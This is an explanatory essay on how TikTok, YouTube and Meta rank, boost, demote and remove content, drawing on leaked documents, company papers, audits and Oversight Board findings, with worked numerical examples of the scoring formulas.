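In December 2021, Ben Smith of The New York Times reported on an internal document that outlined the recommender, as FlowingData (2021) noted at the time. Its title was "TikTok Algo 101", and engineers in Beijing had written it for colleagues without technical training, according to a newsletter that Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, quotes. It contained this formula:

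score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. Most likely, P is the predicted probability that the viewer will like, comment on or play the video, E is the expected playing time, and V is the value TikTok puts on each. The V terms would then be ranking weights like those at X and Facebook. Gizmodo Australia took the formula to count the likes and comments a video already has, but that would give every viewer the same ranking, which makes little sense in a personalized feed.

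The playing time term works differently from the other three because it is an amount and not a probability. If TikTok measures it in seconds, a long video can win even when fewer people start it. Suppose staff value a like at 2, a comment at 5, a play at 0.5 and each second of playing time at 0.1. (These values are invented, since the reports give none.) A 15-second joke competes with a 90-second lesson on fixing a bicycle:

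Joke = 2 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.875

Lesson = 2 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.88

The lesson scores higher even though the viewer is much less likely to play it or like it. If staff cut the value of a second of playing time to 0.02, the joke scores higher, by 0.915 to 0.88. As at X and Facebook, the model has discretion over how each case is judged under a standard that is at the discretion of whoever sets the values.

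According to Carrigan's source, the document also gave the company's "ultimate goal" as more daily users, which it pursued by getting people to return and to stay longer each time. *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) lists four objectives that the system weighs, which can conflict: value to the user now, value to the user over the long term, value to creators and value to the platform. The engineers warned that a user who repeatedly gets the same kind of video will become bored and close the app, so TikTok might apply a variety rule that overrides the score and inserts a "forced recommendation" of something new.

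The engineers called their formula "highly simplified", so the real one surely has more terms. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who read the document for the Times, found little detail in it about how TikTok makes its predictions. He called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", FlowingData reports, and credited TikTok's success to its huge volume of data and its very active users. If McAuley is right, TikTok's model may have more influence than its rivals' models simply because people let it choose videos for them.

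### A model that keeps learning

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has published some of its engineering. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that trains continuously on users' reactions rather than in scheduled rounds. Recommenders usually store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item. To save memory, many systems let several users or items share an embedding, which makes them harder to tell apart. Monolith avoids this sharing and instead saves memory by leaving out users and items that appear too rarely and deleting embeddings that have gone unused.

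Monolith's developers deliberately accepted a less reliable system in return for faster learning. The Monolith paper names short-video ranking as a typical use, but it says the system runs in BytePlus Recommend, a product ByteDance sells to other businesses. It is uncertain how much of TikTok works the same way.

Continuous training makes it harder for staff to check a model in advance. They can test a version in the morning, but by evening it will have trained on another day of viewing and may rank the same videos differently. Staff still decide how rare an item must be before the system ignores it, and how quickly old entries expire.

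### Heating

TikTok staff could also bypass the scoring. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed this practice, known inside the company as heating, based on internal documents and interviews with six current and former employees. Staff entered the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system delivered them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. According to an internal guide, the "MINT Heating Playbook", heated videos made up around 1 to 2 percent of all daily views, which could significantly affect the company's main metrics.

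Heating gives a video a fixed number of views regardless of what the model predicts. It therefore leaves the model less discretion than the multiplier that Twitter reportedly applied to Elon Musk's posts, because a multiplied score still depends on the model's prediction. The software presumably still selected which users saw a heated video, but it could not withhold the video from everyone.

Staff used heating to attract influencers and brands, according to Forbes's sources, whose account is summarized in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. Creators whose videos suddenly do well on TikTok have a reason to keep posting. Some employees also broke the company's rules by heating videos for personal reasons, a misuse Leow (2023) also mentions in *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret 'Heating' Button To Make Any Video Viral*.

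TikTok spokesperson Jamie Favazza told Forbes that the company promotes some videos to "help diversify the content experience", and that these videos make up only 0.002 percent of videos in For You feeds. TikTok also told eMarketer that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion in the country (*TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven*, 2023).

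TikTok's figure and the playbook's can both be true, even though TikTok's is about a thousand times smaller, because TikTok's is a share of videos and the playbook's is a share of views. If 10 million videos shared 1 billion views in a day, they would average 100 views each. At 0.002 percent, 200 of the videos would be heated. If those 200 received 1 percent of the views, they would average 50,000 each, or 500 times the overall average. At 2 percent, they would average 1,000 times the overall average.

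A viewer would hardly notice, since only one or two videos in every hundred would be heated. For an unknown singer, though, 50,000 views instead of 100 could start a career. Some of those viewers will follow the singer, and the model may keep recommending the singer's videos after the boost ends. The average exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because a few hits take most of the views and a heated video may still get far fewer than they do. But most creators don't have hits, and staff could use heating to give one to the creators they chose.

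Other creators could not tell that this had happened. *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses* points out that heated videos carried no label, and Deseret News notes that TikTok had never publicly disclosed the practice. Google and Meta had disclosed similar promotion, some of it for information about vaccines and elections. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step". That seems a modest request, since TikTok already labels advertisements.

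### Faces, and a safety feature held back

Staff can also change how the feed treats a whole category of videos. In October 2024, more than a dozen state attorneys general sued TikTok over harm to young users. Kentucky's office had redacted its complaint improperly, so reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could copy the hidden text, and NPR published details. According to the complaint, an internal report found many "not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and TikTok responded by changing the recommender to show fewer of them.

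TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and it criticized NPR for publishing sealed material. The complaint is one side's account, and the quoted passages do not explain how the change worked. If TikTok automated the change, it would have needed a classifier to rate faces. Staff would have decided that looks should count, but the classifier's ratings would have determined who met the standard, leaving the person in the video with nothing to appeal.

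According to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026), TikTok tested a tool in 2021 to stop its ranking model from showing users too many videos in a row from one category, where each video is harmless but many together may not be. Two US senators say TikTok withheld the tool from some users to measure its effect on engagement. Bell (2026), in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, reports that a teenager who died by suicide was apparently among those users. The senators asked TikTok to explain itself by September 1, 2026.

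Withholding a feature from a comparison group is the normal way to find out what it does, and Facebook planned to test reshare limits the same way. We can't conclude from the death that the tool would have helped. The measure used to judge the test matters more here. If TikTok used engagement to decide whether to give everyone the tool, it treated a safety feature much as Mark Zuckerberg treated the proposed fix for reshares, as something to adopt only if it didn't reduce activity too much. The ranking model did not determine who got the tool.

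### How much of the feed comes from the user

TikTok describes its feed as a reflection of what each user likes. Researchers can test this with data donated by real users, since European data protection law entitles people to download the data a platform holds on them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used this method. According to the paper, the main advantage is that researchers see what ordinary people watched, without relying on their memories or on public videos, which tend to be the popular ones.

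*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) used donated records to divide each person's recommendations into two groups. Exploitation videos resembled something the user had already responded to, while exploration videos had no such link. Exploitation accounted for roughly 30 to 50 percent of the first thousand videos a user saw. The study compared these results with feeds collected by automated accounts and with randomly shuffled feeds to check that the pattern was not a coincidence.

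So at least half of what new users saw had no visible connection to their own behavior. The model may not have chosen all of it freely, since some videos may have been popular everywhere, and others may have been boosted by staff, or inserted for variety as "TikTok Algo 101" describes. The model may also have used similarities that the researchers' method missed. Still, TikTok has considerable room, through its staff or its model, to decide what people see before they have shown any interest in it.

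### The audit of the 2024 election

Ibrahim and colleagues examined how TikTok's recommender used its discretion, in an American audit that The Brazilian Report cited in defense of Brazil's election rule. Between April 30 and November 11, 2024, they created 21 new accounts a week, using false internet and GPS locations to make each appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, partisan accounts watched up to 400 videos favorable to one party. For the next six days, they watched whatever the For You feed served, in batches of ten videos with an hour's pause between batches. Three neutral accounts a week skipped the first day and served as a comparison.

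The team attempted 567 runs and kept 323. Many runs failed because TikTok detected the bots or the internet connection dropped. The team paired Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week, and cut both accounts in each pair to the same number of videos. To train the two sides on comparable material, it also matched the channels used on the first day by follower and like counts, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a post by members of the team.

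Three language models then classified each video by party, and the team used the majority classification. The models worked from English transcripts, which were available for only 23 percent of the unique videos recommended. The team checked a large sample of videos without transcripts and found no significant difference in their split between the parties.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in its final version in *Nature*. PsyPost reports that accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5 percent more from the other side than Republican accounts did. The skew was concentrated in videos attacking Democrats, which TikTok showed to Democratic accounts. It appeared in all three states and remained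 after the team accounted for views, likes, comments, shares and followers.

The accounts only watched videos, so user requests can't explain why they were shown more from the other side. The TikTok study compared two groups with mirror-image histories, which makes it stronger evidence about the recommender than Ye and colleagues' finding that X showed right-leaning authors to accounts that followed nobody.

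Even so, the behavior of real users could be the cause. A video's total likes do not show who liked it. If people who watch Democratic videos often watch attacks on Democrats too, perhaps to argue in the comments, a model trained on their viewing would recommend those attacks to any new account that resembled theirs. The system may also have misclassified Donald Trump's critics as his fans if it grouped videos by tag, because tags naming Trump were among the six most common on Democratic-aligned channels.

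Neither explanation requires anyone at TikTok to have favored a party, but the audit can't rule that out, because staff had a tool for boosting particular videos and boosted videos carried no label. New accounts that never like anything are also a poor guide to the feed of someone who has used the app for years.

The team had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration, but TikTok improved its bot detection after November 11 and the accounts stopped working. The company may only have wanted to keep out spammers, but outsiders could no longer use such accounts to measure the feed, about two months before the legal deadline for ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations.

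### Who controls the recommender in the United States

In 2024, Congress required ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations or face a ban on the app. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship", including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm. American officials feared that China's government could use the app to spread propaganda or collect data.

The new owner, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on January 22, 2026. (The letters stand for "U.S. Data Security".) Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 percent, other investors hold smaller stakes, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. The venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, divides the work as follows:

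- **Retraining:** the venture will retrain, test and update the recommender on American users' data, inside Oracle's US cloud.
- **Inspection:** the venture will review the source code on an ongoing basis with Oracle's help.
- **Moderation:** the venture has the final say over safety policies and what to remove.
- **Business:** ByteDance's side of TikTok will run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and keep the American app compatible with the global one.

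The announcement doesn't mention who owns the recommender. Senator Edward Markey wrote in a letter to the venture's chief, Adam Presser, that ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture. Four months earlier, White House officials had described a different plan, in which Oracle would license a copy and lead the oversight, according to Fortune's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025).

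Retraining alone gives the venture limited control. In the leaked formula, training on American data changes the P and E terms, which are predictions. It need not change the V terms, which set how much a like or a second of viewing counts, or the rules that insert and remove videos. Someone could quietly favor a topic by changing those values or rules, without changing the retrained model.

Markey (2026) asked whether the venture would retrain the whole core system or only parts of it, and on which data. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code in a single transfer or would keep monitoring and overseeing it, how the venture reviews ByteDance's updates, and who trains each model covered by the license. He complained that the venture had released little information about any of this more than four months after the deal.

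Markey doubted that code review would work either. He cited a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain about 2 billion lines of code, and Oracle's estimate that reviewing them would take three years. Reviewers would also have to distinguish commercial reasons for promoting a video from political ones, and the code may look the same in both cases. If ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the venture would have to choose between installing it without review and leaving users exposed while it reviewed the code.

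Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit what the recommender does but can't independently change how it works, or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. The license would show whether this is right, and Markey asked for a copy.

The US government has reached a more favorable conclusion. In July 2026, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. They reasoned that ByteDance had not developed the current American version, because the venture was revising the algorithm, its most important component. Their evidence was a letter in which the venture's own general counsel said that the retraining was under way. In the opinion's summary, they went further and wrote that the venture "has revised"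 the algorithm. The lawyers were interpreting a statute and had no need to test the feed, so their opinion is weak evidence of who controls it. Vought (2026) lifted the ban on August 10 in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

A lawsuit gives nearly the opposite account. In March, a former employee asked to join two investors challenging the deal in a federal appeals court. Their filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleges that the American and global companies still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees ask for and receive aggregated data on American users. The government's lawyers relied on the venture's assurance that ByteDance staff outside the venture are not allowed to directly access data in the secure American system. Both statements could be true, since someone with access could compile totals and send them to ByteDance.

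These are allegations, and the people making them have money at stake. The two investors own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and the former employee lost a job and holds ByteDance stock. The filing also says that users have had serious new problems with the app since the sale, but those problems do not show that anyone has changed the ranking. Ibrahim and colleagues audited TikTok before the sale, so repeating their audit could show whether the American feed now treats partisan accounts differently, provided TikTok's bot detection did not block the test accounts.

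## YouTube's recommendations: watch time, surveys and human raters

Google, which owns YouTube, has published papers on YouTube's recommender for more than a decade, so outsiders can follow how the design changed. TikTok's leaked document describes its recommender at only one moment. YouTube's staff once decided how much each predicted reaction counts, as staff at X and Facebook do, but they have since handed much of that decision to a trained model.

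### From clicks to watch time

In 2012, YouTube changed the goal of its recommendations and began to favor videos that kept people watching over videos that people merely clicked on. The company gave a commercial reason on its blog. People were watching over 4 billion hours of video a month on the site, but the average household also watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". After a similar change to search, YouTube reported "less clicking, more watching".

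*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system in which one neural network selects candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network learns from past clicks, with each click weighted by how long the user then watched. It therefore estimates how long a user will watch a video if YouTube shows it.

A long video can therefore rank above a short one that gets more clicks, as in the TikTok example of the joke and the bicycle lesson. Staff chose viewing time as the quantity to predict, and the network learned which videos produce it.

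### Adding satisfaction

People can watch a video and still not like it. The system described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) therefore predicts engagement (clicks and viewing time) and satisfaction (likes, ratings and dismissals) for each of a few hundred candidate videos. It combines these predictions through a "weighted multiplication", with weights that staff tuned by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

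The paper doesn't disclose the weights. If the system multiplies the predictions together, as the phrase suggests, a video with almost no predicted satisfaction gets a very low score even if the user is certain to click. In X's weighted sum, by contrast, a high chance of one reaction can make up for the lack of another.

The engineers also had to keep the model from learning too much from its own past choices. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks may rate videos highly just because it ranked them first before. In the 2019 paper, the engineers added a small side network that learns how much a video's position contributes to its clicks, and the system leaves out that contribution when it ranks new videos. This raised engagement by 0.24 percent in a live test. The fix covers only position and similar known influences, and the engineers acknowledged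 that their data might contain biases they didn't know about.

Google measured satisfaction in live tests by surveying viewers and asking them to rate videos. Surveys are too expensive to cover more than a tiny share of viewing, so YouTube trains a model on the collected answers to predict what other viewers would have said. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which covers video recommenders in general, describes how such models learn which behavior goes with which survey answers, then predict the missing answers from behavior alone.

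For example, if many people who finish a video about tax returns rate it highly in the survey, the model can predict a high rating from others who finish it but weren't surveyed. It may also wrongly predict that someone who watches pranks until two in the morning and regrets it was satisfied, unless enough similar viewers have answered surveys. The model's predictions therefore determine how far the survey answers are extended to people who didn't give them.

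Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Tests New Internal Metrics For Measuring the Success of a Video* cites a Bloomberg report that YouTube also tested "quality watch time", a measure meant to identify videos that offer something constructive. This measure requires someone at YouTube to define "constructive", whereas surveys let viewers decide what was worth watching.

### A model that learns how to combine predictions

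By 2024, Google had stopped writing YouTube's ranking formula by hand. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learned Ranking Function* that YouTube had been tuning the formula with Bayesian optimization, the automated search that Meta uses for Explore. Google replaced the formula with a small neural network, first on the watch page and later on the home page and in Shorts. Larger models still predict clicks and viewing time. The small network takes in those predictions, along with facts about the user and the video, and learns to order the list to increase users' long-term satisfaction.

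The network treats the user as someone reading down a list. At each video, the user may click, move on to the next one or leave the list. The score is:

score = click ÷ (click + leave) × lift

"Click" and "leave" are the predicted chances that a user looking at the video will click it or leave the list. "Lift" is the network's estimate of how much more satisfaction, now and later, will follow if the user clicks the video than if they leave. Leaving also has some value because the user may come back through the home page or a search.

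In a hypothetical example, video A has a 10 percent chance of a click, a 5 percent chance of making the user leave and a lift of 3. For video B, the figures are 5 percent, 1 percent and 3.6.

A = 0.10 ÷ 0.15 × 3 = 2

B = 0.05 ÷ 0.06 × 3.6 = 3

Video B comes first, partly because it drives fewer people away before they reach the rest of the list. An earlier version of the network multiplied the chance of a click by the lift, which would have put A ahead by 0.30 to 0.18. Google adopted the newer version after it raised the company's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.66 percent.

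YouTube's network learns how much weight to give each prediction, rather than using ratios set by staff, and the weights can differ between users and topics. It therefore has some discretion over the standard for ranking videos, which none of the ranking models at X, Facebook or TikTok clearly has. At X, for example, staff decided in August 2026 that a predicted reply was worth ten times as much as a predicted like.

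Staff still define satisfaction and choose the secondary objectives that the ranking must also serve, though the paper doesn't name these objectives. Software automatically adjusts their weights to keep the balance staff have chosen. Before Google added this mechanism, one change to the network's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15 percent. Afterwards, the same change moved it by 1.46 percent, so engineers could alter the network with less risk of accidentally changing the balance.

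In another test, engineers set the value of leaving the list to zero. Satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two is the goal. The network can't make that choice, and engineers chose satisfaction across the platform.

### Retrieving videos with a language model

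Google has since adapted Gemini, its large language model, to do part of the retrieval by suggesting candidates for both long videos and Shorts (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025, *PLUM*). The system gives each video a short code called a Semantic ID, based on its content and on which other videos people watch with it. Similar videos get similar codes.

The model first trains on equal parts watch histories and video descriptions. It then learns to predict the code of the next video a user clicked. To make recommendations, it generates several codes from up to about 100 of the user's recent views, and YouTube looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5 percent of the codes are invalid.

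Staff use what He and colleagues call a "handcrafted reward signal" to decide which past clicks the model learns from. In one set of experiments, they selected clicks based on signs of engagement and satisfaction. They also chose a way to generate codes, which performed better than random selection but made the suggestions less varied. Within these limits, the model learns for itself which of billions of videos to suggest to each person.

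YouTube's choice of retrieval model affects which creators get an audience. Ruining He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95 percent of what each model showed. PLUM's count was 2.6 times that of YouTube's best previous retrieval model for long videos, and 13 times for Shorts. PLUM had no rule favoring less popular videos, but switching to it spread viewers across many more of them.

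The effect on users was smaller. In live tests, adding PLUM's candidates raised views of long videos by 0.80 percent and satisfaction with them by 0.06 percent, compared with giving the older model the same extra room for candidates. He and colleagues left using PLUM for ranking to future work, so at the time of writing it could suggest videos to the ranking model but couldn't decide where they would appear.

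### How raters teach the system to demote

Since 2019, YouTube has also demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't. It uses a separate process to remove videos that do break them. Outside raters watch a sample of videos and label them according to written guidelines. A classifier trained on these labels picks out other borderline videos, and YouTube recommends those less.

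People therefore set the standard and apply it to the sample, but the classifier decides most cases. Raters might label a video borderline because it claims that fasting cures diabetes, and approve a doctor's lecture on fasting and blood sugar. A third video might resemble both, such as one where a patient describes feeling better after fasting. A rater could check the guidelines for that video, but the classifier can only compare it with the examples raters labeled, and may classify it by the speaker's vocabulary when the guidelines would require judging the claim.

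YouTube claimed that its 2019 changes reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent, according to *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024). This is the company's own figure, and it depends on what YouTube counts as borderline. If YouTube used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the effect, the figure would leave out every borderline video that the classifier missed. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because they would need to recreate YouTube as it was before the change.

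### What the feedback buttons do

Users can try to correct their recommendations with buttons such as "Dislike" and "Not interested". Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested these buttons for Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. For five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of these, the button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals, and in the fifth it did nothing, as a placebo. The sixth group had no extra button.

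The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and had 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations were similar to the rejected videos. They assessed 44,434 of the 163 million video pairs, and a model trained on their judgments classified the rest.

The table gives Mozilla's results for the pairs that the assistants assessed. The last column shows how many similar videos would remain for every 100 that the placebo group saw.

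| Signal sent to YouTube | Similar recommendations prevented | Remaining per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

One user's watch history included a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough. Three months after the user removed it, YouTube was still recommending videos about a boy who ate 150 gummy vitamins and a student who ate gas station sushi.

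YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo Australia that YouTube designed the controls not to filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Bonggolto reports in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* that YouTube also complained that the study failed to "take into account how our systems actually work".

The first objection is partly fair. With "Don't recommend channel", YouTube promises only to block a channel, so it can recommend similar videos from other channels without breaking that promise. Mozilla acknowledged that one click may not be a good reason to suppress a whole subject, and that people's later viewing may justify similar recommendations. But YouTube offers these buttons as the way to manage recommendations, and a user who clicks "Not interested" would reasonably expect to avoid more than one in nine similar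 videos.

Mozilla's volunteers were probably unhappier with YouTube than most people, but this doesn't explain the differences between groups, since the buttons were assigned at random. Participants could also still use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the placebo group did so, the study would understate the buttons' effect.

Hernandez's answer implies that the limits of these controls are at least partly intentional. Staff decided that users could reject a video or a channel but not a whole topic, and the recommender has discretion over whether to show them other, similar videos.

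### Separating the recommender from the user

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading people toward extreme political videos. Earlier audits used bots or people who followed fixed viewing rules, and found politically biased recommendations. Studies of real viewing histories found that people did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time, and that their viewing of such videos closely matched what they read elsewhere online. Neither approach could show what the same person would have watched by following only the recommendations.

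To make that comparison, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used what they call counterfactual bots. They took viewing histories recorded from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125, including 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right material. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. Then they separated:

- The control bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
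- The second bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The third chose at random from the first 30 sidebar videos.
- The fourth chose at random from the first 15 videos on the home page.

On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control bot's. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Another experiment with far-left viewers produced similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

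The experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes the average viewer toward extremes. It is weaker evidence that the recommender plays no part in extreme viewing, because the real people may also have been clicking on recommendations. If 3 of 30 sidebar videos are far-right, a person who always picks one of those watches only far-right videos, while a bot that picks at random watches them 10 percent of the time. The study would attribute the difference to the person's preferences, which do explain the choice, but the recommender still supplied the videos.

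The bots watched at high speed, and the viewing histories came only from desktop computers. The bots also chose videos from lists, so the results may not apply to Shorts, which play one after another like TikTok videos. The team ran the experiments in early 2023, before Google published its work on the learned ranking function and PLUM, so today's recommender may behave differently.

In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar's recommendations were as moderate as those of someone who had never watched far-right videos. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the home page's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

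This helps explain the weak effect of "Not interested". The two studies measured different things, since Mozilla looked at similar videos after a single rejection, while these bots changed everything they watched. But both results are consistent with a recommender that learns mainly from viewing, so watching different videos will probably change people's recommendations more than telling YouTube what they dislike.

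## Meta's removals: confidence thresholds, reviewers and protected accounts

Removing a post takes away its whole audience, not just part of it as a low rank does. Meta relies mainly on software to find the posts it removes from Facebook and Instagram, but its public descriptions don't give the confidence thresholds at which the software acts. Outsiders know more about the later steps, thanks largely to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to check its moderation decisions. In 2022 the board examined cross-check, a program that gives some posts extra review before Meta removes them, and obtained internal figures from the company.

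### From upload to removal

When someone posts a photograph on Instagram, software compares it with the fingerprints of files that Meta has already banned, and classifiers estimate whether it breaks any other rule. Meta removes the photograph automatically if a score is high enough, and may send it to a human reviewer if the score is lower but still suspicious. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, software moves the most severe suspected violations up the review queue, including posts that are spreading quickly.

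A decision to remove a post doesn't always take effect. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, Meta's software ran further checks in 2022, whether a classifier or a person had made the decision:

1. Does the account have an exemption from this particular rule? Meta calls these exemptions "technical corrections" and applied about a thousand a day.
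2. Is the account on a cross-check list? If so, the post stays up until specialists have reviewed it.
3. Does a program called the cross-check ranker give the post a high priority? If so, the post stays up for a few days while it waits for another review.

If every answer is no, the removal goes ahead. Some removed posts then enter a queue for another review, known as HIPO, according to a board decision reproduced by CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law. Software orders the queue by how likely the removal was to be a mistake, how many people the post might reach, how sensitive its topic is and who posted it. Reviewers look at these posts only when they have time.

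Staff chose the factors used in the ranking, but the software's estimates determine which posts a person will look at. Although the software never decides whether a post breaks Meta's standards, it still affects the outcome, because the original decision stands for any post that no reviewer reaches.

### A million mistakes a day

Meta told the board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The board worked out what would happen if 99 percent of them were correct:

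100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 mistakes a day

These mistakes include both posts that Meta wrongly leaves up and posts it wrongly removes. The 99 percent is an assumption, and Meta's later figures suggest it was too high. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

Meta could reduce wrongful removals immediately by raising its thresholds. In the invented example below, a classifier has given 15,000 posts a score of at least 0.80. Of these, 13,850 break the rules and 1,150 don't.

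| Threshold for automatic removal | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Violations not removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15,000 | 1,150 | 0 | 92.3% |
| 0.90 | 10,000 | 400 | 4,250 | 96% |
| 0.98 | 4,000 | 40 | 9,890 | 99% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 prevents 360 wrongful removals but leaves another 5,640 violations up, or about 16 for each mistake avoided. That may be a good trade for mild insults but a very bad one for threats. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on whether a reviewer will look at the posts below the threshold. The classifier's scores are the same in every row, so staff choose between the rows.

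The board was concerned that Meta's main public measure of success was prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. A company can lower prevalence by removing more posts, and wrongful removals don't raise it. The board suspected that this encouraged Meta to automate removals and pay less attention to context.

A higher threshold also doesn't prevent mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. In a 2020 case, Meta's software removed an Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer for nudity, with no person involved. The nudity rule has an exception for health-related images, which should have protected the post. The classifier may well have detected nudity correctly, and could have given the post a score of 0.99, but it missed the reason for the nudity, on which the exception depends.

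Meta recognized the mistake only after the board took up the case. This is a slow way to correct a classifier because the board decides very few cases. It had recently issued only three opinions in a quarter, according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*.

### How free the reviewers are

A human reviewer might not have weighed the post's purpose either. Meta reserves some rules for specialist teams because applying them requires context. In 2022, for instance, ordinary reviewers could not decide whether a post was a violent threat against a law enforcement official. They also could not leave up a post that broke a rule on the grounds that it was newsworthy, or that it went against the rule's wording but not its intent.

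The board reported that cross-check sent about 0.01 percent of the content identified for enforcement to reviewers with these powers. Out of 100 million items a day, that would be about 10,000. Even if all of them were mistakes, they would be only 1 percent of the million mistakes in the board's example.

Meta defended the restriction by saying that the quality and consistency of decisions suffer when larger groups of reviewers make context-specific judgments. The concern is reasonable, because two people free to interpret a joke may treat it differently. But Meta had also repeatedly said that the same policies apply to everyone. The board rightly called this misleading, since most users' posts never reached anyone who could apply all of the policies.

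A reviewer's decision may not be final even within these limits. A system called Dynamic Multi Review can send a case to several people and settle it by majority vote. The number of reviews depends on how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. Posts in some languages go to non-native speakers, who use translations and software that highlights slurs.

Extra reviews help only if the reviewers don't all make the same mistake. In a case about a wampum belt, several reviewers wrongly judged an Indigenous artist's work that responded to hatred. If they all followed a rule that left no room for the artist's purpose, more reviewers would not have helped.

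Reviewers have more influence as a group. Their labels train the classifiers, and Meta also uses samples they label to estimate how much harmful content is on its platforms. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labeled the samples, which would mean that the actual share didn't necessarily rise.

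So the people who write the rules and train the reviewers have most of the discretion over the standard, much as discretion moved from Dutch grant officials to the people who designed their software. Individual reviewers have some discretion over a case when the rules are unclear, unless colleagues outvote them. Meta says people will continue to write the policies and make the most complex decisions as language models take over more of the reviewing.

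### The accounts on the cross-check lists

In 2013, Facebook started the program that became cross-check. Staff listed accounts for which a wrongful removal seemed especially risky, such as those of elected officials, journalists and major business partners. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the program in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen. They included a 2019 internal review that found that favoritism toward listed users was widespread and "not publicly defensible", as Platformer recounts. "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," the review said. Facebook had "whitelisted" some users, making them immune from penalties, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*, and most posts the program flagged never got the extra review. The Journal also reported that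 some users could avoid any penalty by editing or deleting a post that broke the rules within 24 hours.

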